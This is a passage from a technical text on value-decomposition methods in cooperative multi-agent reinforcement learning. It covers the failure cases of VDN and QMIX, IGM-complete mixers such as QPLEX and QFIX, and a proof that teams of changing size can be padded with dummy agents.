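A replay buffer can violate the first assumption even if every policy that filled it was decentralised. If half the buffer comes from a time when both robots kept left and half from a time when both kept right, one robot's choice predicts the other's. VDN still fits the best sum to such data, but the formula no longer describes that sum. Wang and colleagues show that a formula without either assumption would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known closed-form solution,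 so they think a general formula is unlikely.

### A game in which the best sum picks the wrong action

Son and colleagues tested VDN on a one-step game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The payoff is 8 if both agents take action 1, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Because the game ends after one step, the targets are the payoffs.

Suppose the data come from uniformly random actions. When an agent takes action 1, its partner takes each of the three actions a third of the time, so the average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33. When the agent takes action 2 or 3, the average is (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The average over all nine joint actions is −4.44. Each agent's utility for an action is that action's average payoff minus half the overall average, which gives −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11 for action 1 and −4 + 2.22 = −1.78 for actions 2 and 3.

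| Joint action | True payoff | Best-fitting sum | VDN as trained by Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take action 1 | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 |
| Exactly one takes action 1 | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 |
| Neither takes action 1 | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 |

The sum is lowest for the best joint action, so the agents avoid action 1 and get a payoff of 0. Son and colleagues trained the networks for 20,000 steps with fully random actions. The learned values differ somewhat from the exact fit but are in the same order, and the agents chose actions 3 and 2. Several later methods with richer mixing functions find the payoff of 8.

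The agents' wrong choice results from both the additive form and the least-squares fit. No sum of utilities can reproduce these payoffs, but many sums would lead the agents to the right choice, such as one with utilities of 4 for action 1 and 0 for the others. Least squares doesn't select these utilities because it weights each joint action by how often it occurs in the data, and under uniform sampling agents miscoordinate on action 1 four times as often as they coordinate on it.

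Now let each agent take action 1 with probability $p$. The average payoff is $8p - 12(1-p) = 20p - 12$ for an agent that takes action 1, and $-12p$ for an agent that doesn't. Action 1 has the higher utility if

$$20p - 12 > -12p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{3}{8}$$

Uniform sampling over three actions gives $p = 1/3$, just below the threshold. If the designer deleted action 3, which has the same payoffs as action 2, uniform sampling would give $p = 1/2$ and the agents would learn to earn 8. So the outcome depends on the data as well as the class of functions, and a redundant action can change it. A harsher penalty raises the threshold, though never above one half. With a penalty of −100 instead of −12, the threshold would be about 0.48.

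During training, $p$ depends on the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ and on which actions the agents currently favour. If both agents favour action 1, then $p = 1 - 2\varepsilon/3$, which is above 3/8 for any $\varepsilon$ below 15/16, so they continue to favour it. If neither does, then $p = \varepsilon/3$, which is at most 1/3, so this exploration does not lead them to favour it at any $\varepsilon$. Training usually starts with $\varepsilon$ close to 1, so the first accurate fit already gives the wrong actions the highest utilities, and lowering $\varepsilon$ then makes action 1 rarer.

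Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a joint action a *stable point* if training under the conditions it creates leads the agents to choose it again. They argue that suboptimal stable points are the main reason value decomposition methods end up with poor joint actions, and that earlier researchers missed this because they studied only training that already favours the best joint action.

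### When the values diverge

In tasks with many steps, the fitted sum is also used to compute the next round's targets, so errors can build up. Ordinary Q-iteration with a table avoids this because its update is a *contraction*, meaning that each round shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The estimates then converge to the true values from any starting point. Wang and colleagues prove that the update is no longer a contraction when a sum is fitted.

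The counterexample has two agents with two actions each. The agents start in a state where they earn 1 if both take the first action and 0 otherwise. They stay in this state unless both take the second action, which moves them permanently to a state without rewards. The best policy is for both agents to always take the first action, which is worth 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Let $V$ be the current estimate of the best value in the first state, and suppose the data are uniformly random. The estimate for the dead-end state fades to zero, so the targets are $1 + \gamma V$ if both agents take the first action, $\gamma V$ if only one does, and 0 if neither does. By the closed form, the new estimate is

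$$V_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{5}{4}\,\gamma V$$

The factor 5/4 comes from double counting. One agent's first action is enough to keep the team in the first state, but the sum counts the prevented loss once for each agent. If $\gamma$ is above 4/5, the estimate grows without limit. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an estimate that starts at 0 is about 13.5 after ten rounds, already above the true value, and about 2,160 after fifty. In this table the first action keeps the higher utility, so the agents would still act correctly. That isn't guaranteed with a neural network, because its weights affect many situations at once. When Wang and colleagues trained VDN on the same task, its values also diverged.

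They also tested learning from stored data on nine StarCraft II maps. They trained one VDN team in the usual way, saved all its experience, and trained new teams only on that experience. The new VDN teams did poorly, while teams trained with two methods that can represent any joint value consistent with IGM did much better. The result fits the theory, although poor play doesn't show that the values diverged.

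### Stability near the best policy

The remedy in the theory is *on-policy* data, which come from the agents' current policy. In the two-state task, suppose each agent takes the first action with probability $q$. The update becomes

$$V_{\text{new}} = 2q - q^2 + \gamma\big(1 + (1-q)^2\big)V$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each agent takes its preferred first action 95% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor on $V$ is about 0.902, and the estimate settles at 10.2, close to the true value of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate still settles, but at about 133 instead of the true value of 100. Wang and colleagues likewise found stable learning in this task with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and 0.01.

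The paper's general theorem covers an algorithm that collects a fresh dataset in every round, using its current policy plus a little exploration, at rate $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, there is a region of estimates around the optimal values that the algorithm never leaves once it has entered. The agents choose the optimal joint actions everywhere in this region, and the algorithm's update leaves at least one set of estimates there unchanged. The paper describes this as local convergence.

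The theorem assumes unlimited samples in each round, observations that reveal the state, and a very small $\varepsilon$. One step of the proof requires the probability of each exploratory action to be below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. For ten robots with six actions each, the bound is less than one in ten trillion. This condition is sufficient, and much larger values can work, as the two-state task shows, but the theorem doesn't cover the exploration rates that people use. Most implementations also reuse old experience from a replay buffer instead of collecting a new dataset each round.

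The theorem also requires a unique optimal policy. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the XOR game, in which two agents receive a reward of 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. With uniform data, the best-fitting sum of utilities gives every joint action a value of 0.5, so neither agent has a preference. If both then choose the first action more often, the second has a higher expected reward for each, so both switch, and in the next round both switch back. The paper proves that value decomposition can't represent this game's payoff, and that policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, converge to an optimal solution.

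The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach the stable region. In the payoff game with 8 and −12, agents that already favour action 1 keep favouring it, but agents that start by acting at random never come to favour it, no matter how accurate their fits are.

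## Richer ways to combine utilities that keep per-agent maximisation

Agents trained with a plain sum of utilities can miss the best joint action. In the payoff game, they avoid the only joint action with a payoff of 8. A more flexible mixing function might fit the joint value better, but it must still let each agent find, on its own, its part of the best joint action.

### QMIX: a sum replaced by a monotonic network

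QMIX lets the mixing function be any function that never falls when an agent's utility rises:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1,\ldots,Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

The subscript $s$ means the function can change with the state. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out that this weaker condition gives IGM, so agents can act separately even if the joint value is not a sum of their utilities.

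To see why, start from any joint action and let the agents switch to their individually best actions one at a time. Each switch raises that agent's utility or leaves it unchanged, so the joint value can't fall. After $N$ switches, every agent is taking its own best action. This works from any starting point, so no joint action is better than the final one. If $f_s$ is flat somewhere, other joint actions may tie with it. QMIX therefore guarantees only the looser definition of IGM, which is why Tao and colleagues use that definition.

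Suppose two robots can each wait or grip a crate. The team earns 0 if both wait, 1 if one grips and 8 if both do. No sum fits these values, because gripping adds 1 when the other robot waits and 7 when it grips. With uniform data, the best-fitting sum gives −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. A monotonic function can be exact. Give each robot a utility of 0 for waiting and 1 for gripping, let $x$ be the total, and use

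$$f(x) = x + 6\max(0,\,x-1)$$

This gives 0, 1 and 8. It is also a tiny neural network, with two hidden units and no negative weights.

The mixing function also changes how the agents learn. In VDN every agent receives the same error, while QMIX multiplies the error for agent $i$ by the slope $\partial f_s/\partial Q_i$, which in this example is 1 when both robots wait and 7 when both grip. An error in the value of gripping together therefore changes the utilities more than an equal error in the value of waiting together. An agent learns nothing from the error where its slope is zero.

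The mixer is a small network that takes the $N$ utilities as inputs. Its weights must be non-negative, but its biases can have any sign. The weights come from *hypernetworks*, separate networks that each take the state as input and output the weights of one layer of the mixer. Taking the absolute value of these outputs makes them non-negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some implementations instead use softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), explains that if the state entered the mixer alongside the utilities, the joint value could never fall when a state variable rose. With hypernetworks, a crowded aisle can lower the value of one joint action and raise that of another. The designer discards the mixer and hypernetworks after training.

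### Why the payoff game still defeats QMIX

Under a monotonic mixer, an agent's ranking of its own actions can't depend on what its teammates do. In the payoff game it has to. Action 1 is better than action 2 if the partner also takes action 1 (8 against −12) and worse if the partner doesn't (−12 against 0). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that two actions per agent are enough for the conflict:

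$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -12 \\ -12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A monotonic mixer would need agent 2 to prefer its first action to match the first row, but its second action to match the second row. The matrix still satisfies IGM if each agent assigns utility 1 to its first action and 0 to its second, because both then choose their first action and get the highest joint value, 8. So some joint values allow agents to maximise separately even though no monotonic mixer can represent them.

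A mixer that can't represent the payoffs might still rank the best joint action first. When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on the full game with three actions, it learned values of about −8 whenever an agent took action 1 and about 0 otherwise, so the agents again earned 0. The average squared error of such a fit is about 35.6. In this version of the game, a better monotonic fit exists, but training didn't reach it. That fit gives 8 to the best joint action and −6 to the other eight, for an error of 32, and agents using it would earn 8.

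In a variant that Tao and colleagues analyse, even the best fit fails. They replace two of the zeros with 3 and 5:

$$\text{payoffs} \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -12 & -12 \\ -12 & 3 & 0 \\ -12 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{best fit} \begin{pmatrix} -8 & -8 & -8 \\ -8 & 1 & 1 \\ -8 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{best fit with 8 on top} \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -5 & -5 \\ -5 & -5 & -5 \\ -5 & -5 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

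The middle matrix has an average squared error of 36.22 and leads the agents to the payoff of 5. To rank the best joint action highest, the mixer must give all the others the same value, which raises the error to 45.56. A QMIX trained perfectly on uniform data would therefore learn the middle matrix and select the wrong joint action.

### QTRAN: an unrestricted joint value and extra losses

Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, puts no restriction on the joint value. It trains one network to estimate $Q_{tot}$ and, alongside it, a sum of utilities that the agents use to act. The two needn't agree everywhere. In the form that Qu and colleagues use, the requirement is

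$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action in which each agent takes its individually best action, and $V$ is a correction that doesn't depend on the action. The corrected sum must equal the true $Q_{tot}$ at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and be at least as high as $Q_{tot}$ at every other joint action. IGM follows because the corrected sum is highest at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, so no other joint action can have a higher $Q_{tot}$.

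In the payoff game, utilities of 4 for action 1 and 0 for the other actions meet this requirement. Their sum matches the payoff except when exactly one agent takes action 1, when the sum is 4 and the payoff is −12. A least-squares fit would penalise that error heavily, but QTRAN doesn't penalise it because overestimating a joint action the agents don't choose does no harm.

Meeting the requirement exactly means solving a linear optimisation problem that includes every joint action. QTRAN instead penalises squared violations on the sampled data, so IGM holds only as far as training drives these penalties to zero. Rashid and colleagues report that this loss is hard to optimise and that QTRAN performs poorly on complex tasks such as StarCraft II. Son and colleagues also argue that their conditions are necessary for IGM if rescaling and shifting the utilities is allowed, but Baisero and colleagues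 point out that the proof only shows that one suitable rescaling exists.

### Covering every joint value that satisfies IGM

A class of mixing functions is *IGM-complete* if it contains all the combinations of utilities and joint values that satisfy IGM, and no others. VDN and QMIX contain no others but miss many. To build a complete class, it helps to work with *advantages*, which measure how far an action falls short of the best one:

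$$A_i(h_i,a_i) = Q_i(h_i,a_i) - \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i,a_i'), \qquad A(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}')$$

An advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

The first attempt to express IGM through advantages came with QPLEX, a method from 2020. Its condition had two parts. At a best joint action, the joint advantage and all the individual advantages had to be zero. At any other joint action, the joint advantage had to be negative and no individual advantage could be positive. Baisero and colleagues found a counterexample with two agents, each of which chooses 0 or 1. Both agents are indifferent, so $A_1 = A_2 = 0$ for every action, and the joint advantage is

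$$A(a_1,a_2) = -(a_1-a_2)^2$$

This is the earlier crate example, in which each robot's utility is the same for every direction. IGM fails because the two robots may push in different directions. The old condition still holds because matching actions have a joint advantage of 0 and mismatched actions have −1.

The old condition allowed every individual advantage to be zero while the joint advantage was negative. The corrected condition rules this out:

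$$A(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = 0 \iff A_i(h_i,a_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

The joint actions that satisfy the left side are the best joint actions, and those that satisfy the right side are the combinations of individually best actions. Under the stricter form of IGM, these two sets are equal, which proves the claim.

QPLEX itself was never affected by the mistake, because it builds the joint advantage as a weighted sum of individual ones, and a weighted sum of zeros is zero. Its full formula is

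$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \Big[ w_i(\mathbf{h})\,V_i(h_i) + b_i(\mathbf{h}) + w_i(\mathbf{h})\,\lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_i(h_i,a_i) \Big]$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s highest utility, the weights $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are positive, and the biases $b_i$ can be anything. Unlike QMIX's weights, $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action. It sets how much a departure from an agent's best action costs in that particular combination, though it can never turn the cost into a gain.

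In the payoff game, suppose each agent's advantage is 0 for action 1 and −1 for the other two, and the terms that don't depend on the action add up to 8. With $w_i = 1$, QPLEX matches the payoffs exactly if the weight is 20 on the agent that doesn't choose action 1 when there is only one, and 4 on each agent when neither chooses it. The joint value is then 8 when both agents choose action 1, −12 when only one does, and 0 when neither does.

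Baisero and colleagues show that most of this machinery isn't needed for completeness. They start from

$$Q_{tot} = w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, f(A_1,\ldots,A_N) + b(\mathbf{h})$$

where $w$ is positive and $f$ is zero if all the individual advantages are zero and negative otherwise. To match any joint value that satisfies IGM, set $b$ to the value of the best joint action and $w$ to the required joint advantage divided by $f$. Where $f$ is zero, IGM makes the required advantage zero as well, so any $w$ will do. Their method, QFIX, uses the joint advantage of an existing mixer as $f$. Added to VDN, it becomes

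$$Q_{tot} = w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i(h_i,a_i) + b(\mathbf{h})$$

In the payoff game, $b$ is 8, and $w$ is 20 when one agent departs and 4 when both do. These numbers are the same as for QPLEX, but a single weight applies to the whole team. For both methods, "complete" means that large enough networks can approximate any joint value that satisfies IGM, except for some pathological functions that no real task is likely to produce.

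The version they use in experiments keeps VDN's sum and adds a correction:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i + w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w > -1$$

If $w$ and $b$ are zero, this is plain VDN. The learner also stops gradients from reaching the agents through the advantages in the correction. Each agent is then updated as in VDN, but with an error computed from the richer joint value. Baisero and colleagues found that this helps but don't fully know why. They hypothesise that without the block, a weight near −1 would almost erase the signal about which action was better, and a very large weight would overwhelm everything else.

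### What IGM doesn't guarantee

Baisero and colleagues stress that IGM doesn't guarantee that training converges or that the team learns an optimal policy. Solving a general Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete whatever the mixer, and all these methods are heuristics. A complete mixer removes one source of error because it can express joint values that a sum or a monotonic network can't.

Even an IGM-complete mixer can't express every joint value. Suppose robot 1 sees which of two docks has a truck, and robot 2 doesn't. Given both robots' histories, the best joint action sends robot 2 to the dock with the truck. But robot 2's utilities depend only on its own history, so they rank the docks the same way whichever dock has the truck. No set of utilities therefore satisfies IGM for this joint value.

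### How a complete mixer gets stuck

Training can also settle on a bad joint action even when the mixer can represent a better solution. Tao and colleagues attribute this to parts of the loss that depend on which actions the agents currently prefer, and that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly. In QPLEX, one such part is the selection of each agent's best action.

In the payoff game, suppose the data are uniform and both agents currently prefer action 2, which gives a payoff of 0. QPLEX can't give any joint action a higher value than the current choice, so it can't assign 8 to the joint action in which both take action 1. The closest it can get is to shrink the weights for that joint action towards zero, which raises its value to that of the current choice. Both joint actions then have a value of 4, halfway between their payoffs of 0 and 8, while the other seven fit exactly. With the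 weights at zero, the remaining error no longer changes either agent's utility for action 1, so the agents continue to prefer action 2. If they had started out preferring action 1, the same mixer would have fitted every payoff.

The joint action in which both take action 2 is therefore a stable point. Tao and colleagues call such a point strongly stable if every best fit leads back to it and weakly stable if only some do. To guarantee the best joint action, a method would need it to be strongly stable and nothing else to be stable. None of three methods they examine meets both conditions:

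- QPLEX can have several stable points. In one of their examples, it has two bad ones in a game that QMIX solves easily.
- Weighted QMIX gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem no better than the current choice. In some games the best joint action isn't stable, however small that weight is.
- ResQ adds a correction that is zero or negative to a monotonic mixer and switches it off at the current choice. The best joint action is its only stable point but always a weak one, so the agents can find it and lose it again.

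Their remedy, multi-round value factorization (MRVF), gives up on finding the best joint action in one attempt. In the first round, a monotonic mixer fits the estimated joint values and the agents choose. In each later round, the mixer fits only the improvement over the previous choice:

$$\max\big(Q(\mathbf{a}) - Q(\mathbf{a}_{\text{previous}}),\ 0\big)$$

In the variant with 3 and 5, the first round finds the payoff of 5. The second round's targets are 3 for the best joint action and 0 for every other, which a monotonic mixer can represent exactly. The agents then choose the best joint action, and the process stops because the next round brings no improvement.

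If each round strictly improves on the last until the best joint action is found, a finite number of rounds is enough. Tao and colleagues prove that this improvement happens under two main assumptions. The first is that a single random draw decides whether the whole team explores, and that the probability of exploring is small enough. The second is that QMIX always finds the best monotonic fit. The QMIX that Son and colleagues trained on the payoff game did not find it. The method also needs accurate estimates of the joint values.

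One test of MRVF used random one-step games in which agents earn a positive payoff only if they all make matching choices. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions have a positive payoff. MRVF found the best one every time, while QMIX earned close to the smallest positive payoff. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions have a positive payoff. These were too rare for MRVF to find, but it still did better than the other methods.

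MRVF gives up some of the decentralisation that makes value decomposition attractive. Each agent still maximises its own utility, but it must receive its teammates' choices between rounds. A central network must also check whether the new choice is better, and in most of the StarCraft experiments that network received the full state. A warehouse fleet could use MRVF only if the robots had a reliable connection at every step.

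### When the mixer sees the state and the agents don't

QMIX's mixer uses the full state during training, while its agents act on their own histories. This could cause trouble. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors and opening the wrong one is costly. A joint value that includes the state recommends opening the correct door, but robots that can't see the parcel may do better to wait. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define IGM using the average over the states that are possible given the histories:

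$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\big] = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \ldots,\ \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(h_N,a_N)\Big)$$

They prove that QMIX satisfies this condition. Its mixer is monotonic in every state, so the state can change the value of a joint action but not which joint action is best. The agents' individually best actions therefore form the best joint action whatever the true state is, and also on average across states. QPLEX satisfies the condition for the same reason. The proof doesn't carry over to Weighted QMIX, whose original theory assumes that the agents see the full state.

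Marchesini and colleagues show that the usual QPLEX code is not IGM-complete. It computes its weights from the state instead of the joint history, so different joint histories in the same state must share the same weights. Baisero and colleagues show that QFIX also loses completeness when its weights depend only on the state, and that completeness returns, after averaging over states, if the weights depend on both the state and the joint history. But they used the state-only version in their StarCraft experiments to match existing code, so those experiments tested mixers that are richer than QMIX but not complete.

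It is also unclear how much the state helps. Marchesini and colleagues replaced it with random noise or zeros on a StarCraft-style map and retuned the methods. QMIX's average return fell from 15.8 with the state to 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros. QPLEX's rose from 16.2 to 18.0 with noise and 18.3 with zeros, but its result with the state had a standard error of 2.1, so the gain may be due to chance. Rashid and colleagues concluded from their tests that QMIX needs the state to perform consistently across tasks. Both sets of results suggest that the state helps QMIX, but they don't show that every mixer needs it.

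### Which mixers need a fixed number of agents

A sum can have any number of terms. If an eleventh robot joins a team of ten, VDN sums eleven utilities, and if one of the ten leaves, it sums nine. The mixer has no weights that would need to change.

A standard QMIX mixer has a separate set of weights for each position in the list of agents. In the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first hypernetwork outputs 32 weights per agent, or 320 for ten robots. An eleventh utility would have no weights, and if only nine robots are present, the mixer still needs a tenth input. Because the weights are tied to positions, the joint value can also change when two robots swap places in the list, which never happens when the utilities are simply summed.

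QPLEX has the same limitation, with a separate weight model for each agent. QFIX needs only one weight for the whole team, but the network that computes it takes every agent's action as input, in one-hot form, and so has a fixed input size too. The mixers that Baisero and colleagues trained on one set of StarCraft II tasks show how the number of parameters grows with the team:

| Mixer | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
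|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QFIX added to VDN | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |

Some of this growth comes from the state, which is itself a longer list when there are more units to describe.

VDN's sum can combine utilities from any number of agents, but the agents' own networks may not work with a different team size. In these experiments every agent, including those trained with VDN, received a one-hot identity with one entry per team member, so a network trained on a team of ten has no input for an eleventh agent.

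## Proof that a changing team can be written as a fixed team with dummy agents

With padding, a network built for ten agents always has ten slots, however many robots are on the floor. Padding is sound only if the ten-slot game is equivalent to the original, with the same possible sequences of events and the same rewards. Sharma and colleagues state this equivalence as a lemma, and their construction is short enough to check line by line.

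### The padded game

The original game has a finite list of $N$ agents that could ever be present. A function $L$ takes the state and returns the set of agents present in it. For example, if the state of a warehouse includes a list of the robots on the floor, $L$ returns the robots on that list. Only present agents act, so the joint action has one entry for each of them. The transition rules $T$ give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the present agents' actions.

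Sharma and colleagues call this a *fluid* game, because every agent also has a "spawn" action that adds a teammate. In their experiments, the new agent gets the lowest free number. If all $N$ agents are already present, spawning doesn't change the state.

To get a game that always has $N$ players, they first make each agent's legal actions depend on the state:

$$\mathcal{A}_i^+(s) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{A}_i & \text{if } i \in L(s) \\ \{\text{no-op}\} & \text{if } i \notin L(s) \end{cases}$$

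The new transition rules discard the no-ops and apply the original rules to the actions that remain:

$$T^+(s' \mid s, a_1,\ldots,a_N) = T\big(s' \mid s, \{a_i : i \in L(s)\}\big)$$

Present agents keep their original rewards, and absent agents get zero:

$$R_i^+(s,\mathbf{a}) = \begin{cases} R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) & \text{if } i \in L(s) \\ 0 & \text{if } i \notin L(s) \end{cases}$$

### Why the two games are equivalent

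The padded game is Markov because the right-hand sides of these formulas contain only the current state and joint action. It is stationary because none of them contains the time step. The set of legal actions does change during play, but only when the state changes.

Each legal joint action in the original game corresponds to exactly one in the padded game, because an absent agent's only legal action is a no-op. Adding a no-op for every absent agent turns an original joint action into its padded version, and deleting those no-ops turns it back. Padding therefore doesn't increase the number of legal joint actions. If four of ten robots are present and each of those four has six actions, both games have 6⁴ = 1,296 legal joint actions.

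The same holds for policies. An absent agent has to choose the no-op with probability 1, so a policy for the present agents extends to all $N$ slots in only one way. Suppose the agents follow policies $\pi_i$ and the game starts in state $s_0$. In the original game, the probability of a particular sequence of joint actions and states is

$$\prod_{t=0}^{k-1} \Big[\prod_{i \in L(s_t)} \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)\Big]\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

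In the padded game, the inner product runs over all $N$ slots, but each absent agent contributes a factor of 1. The transition probabilities are equal by definition, so every sequence has the same probability in both games. Present agents receive the same rewards along each sequence and absent agents add no reward, so the expected discounted returns are equal.

The argument needs more care when agents act on their own histories instead of the state. The lemma leaves the observation functions unchanged, so it doesn't specify what an empty slot observes. If slot 3 recorded camera images while empty, a robot that later took the slot would know things that a newcomer in the original game couldn't. The designer can prevent this by giving empty slots a fixed blank observation and making policies ignore the blanks. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) describes absence this way for a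 related model, in which an agent's history gains no entries while it is away and continues when it returns. An agent that counted its blanks would know how long it had been gone, unlike its counterpart in that model. A different robot that takes over the slot should start with an empty history.

An agent also has to know which actions are available, so Saleh Abadi and colleagues add a list of them to each agent's observation. They assume that sensor noise never affects this list.

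Sharma and colleagues study only games in which agents create teammates, and they leave agent death to future work. But the construction works for any function $L$, including one that removes agents as the state changes. If a robot's battery runs out and the next state no longer lists it as present, the same formulas turn its slot into a dummy.

### An example with three slots

Suppose a team starts with agent 1 alone and can have up to three agents. At each step, each present agent can work, which earns 1, or spawn, which earns nothing but adds a teammate if a slot is free. If two agents spawn at once and only one slot is free, only one teammate is added. The state is the set of present agents.

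| Present agents | Padded joint action | Total reward | Agents present next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work, no-op, no-op | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | spawn, no-op, no-op | 0 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | work, work, no-op | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | work, spawn, no-op | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 | spawn, work, no-op | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 | spawn, spawn, no-op | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | any of eight combinations of work and spawn | number of agents working | 1, 2, 3 |

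The same table holds at every step of the game, and an arrival only moves the team to another row. There are two legal joint actions with one agent present, four after another spawns, and eight with a full team. If a learner recorded only the actions, the rules would seem to change after each arrival.

Suppose the team maximizes total reward with a discount factor of 0.9. A full team that always works earns 3 per step, for a total value of 30. With two agents present, the best choice is for one to work while the other spawns, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. If both worked for one more step first, the value would be 2 + 0.9 × 28 = 27.2. With one agent present, spawning is worth 0.9 × 28 = 25.2, and working for one more step first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 25.2 = 23.68. The best plan is therefore to spawn twice as soon as possible. Calculating these values from joint actions of varying length, without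 any no-ops, gives the same numbers.

### What the state has to contain

The lemma requires the number of agents to have a finite upper bound, the state to determine which agents are present, and arrivals and departures to depend on the state rather than on an external schedule.

Padding requires a cap on the number of agents, which sets the number of slots. In the games that Sharma and colleagues study, the cap is part of the rules, because spawning has no effect when the team is full. A real depot may have no such rule. If the designer allows for ten vans and an eleventh arrives, the padded game has no slot for it, so it describes a depot that turned the van away. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that when nobody knows the maximum, the designer has to pick some arbitrarily large number. The lemma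 holds for any number that is large enough, but unused slots are a disadvantage once neural networks have to process them.

The cap limits how many vans are present at once, so a depot that hundreds of vans pass through in a year can still use ten slots. Each slot then represents many vans, one after another. This doesn't matter if the only reward is the team's, but if each van has its own reward, a slot's return combines the rewards of several vans.

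The state must determine which agents are on the team because $L$ takes only the state as input. Suppose the state of a warehouse lists the parcels but not the robots. The parcels might lie in the same places on two occasions, with robot 2 on the floor for only one of them. Both occasions would count as the same state, but robot 2's legal actions and the transition probabilities would differ, so the lemma's formulas would have no definite values.

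The simplest fix is to add a "present or absent" entry to the state for each slot. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) calls this the naive approach for an agent that plans around its neighbours, and instead puts the entry inside the agent's model of each neighbour. Adding entries for ten slots makes the state space larger, since they have 1,024 possible combinations of values, but the lemma requires only that the state contain this information.

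Sometimes the state also has to include what causes agents to join or leave. If robots leave when their batteries are empty, the next departure can't be predicted from the state unless it includes the battery levels. The firefighting agents of Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave when they run out of suppressant, which is part of their state. Newcomers may also differ from the agents they replace. If a new robot can lift twice as much as the old one, the state has to include this for as long as the robot stays. *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents each change in a team as an event that includes who joins, who leaves, and details such as the replacement's capability.

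The lemma also covers random arrivals if their probability depends only on the state and the joint action. For example, a new agent may arrive with probability 0.1 at every step. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) makes this assumption in its model of a learner whose teammates come and go, where a single random draw determines both the next state and the next set of agents.

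A team that changes on an outside timetable doesn't fit this construction. For example, a manager might add a second agent to the three-slot team at step 5, whatever the first agent does. If agent 1 works at step 2, the next state has one agent, but if it works just before the manager acts, the next state has two. The same state and joint action can then lead to different results, so the game is no longer stationary. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows this problem in its definition, which indexes the set of active agents by time step and lets agents, tasks and the environment change over time.

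Adding the clock to the state splits the row for agent 1 working into one row for each step, so the rules no longer change over time. If the timetable repeats every day and the clock counts minutes, the three possible teams become 3 × 1,440 = 4,320 states. If the timetable varies, for example because a dispatcher draws up a new one each morning, the state has to include that day's timetable as well as the time. The agents don't necessarily see the time or the timetable. Agents without a clock may not anticipate the arrival and may play worse, but this is ordinary partial observability, and the game is still stationary.

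### Does an equilibrium exist?

Sharma and colleagues use the lemma to prove that every fluid game has a stationary Nash equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can increase its expected return by changing only its own policy. In a stationary one, each policy may choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

The argument relies on Fink's proof, in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964), that such an equilibrium exists in any discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions. Fink starts from an arbitrary stationary policy for each player. If the other players keep their policies, each player faces a single-agent problem. The update for that problem is a contraction, like ordinary Q-iteration, so each state has exactly one best achievable value.

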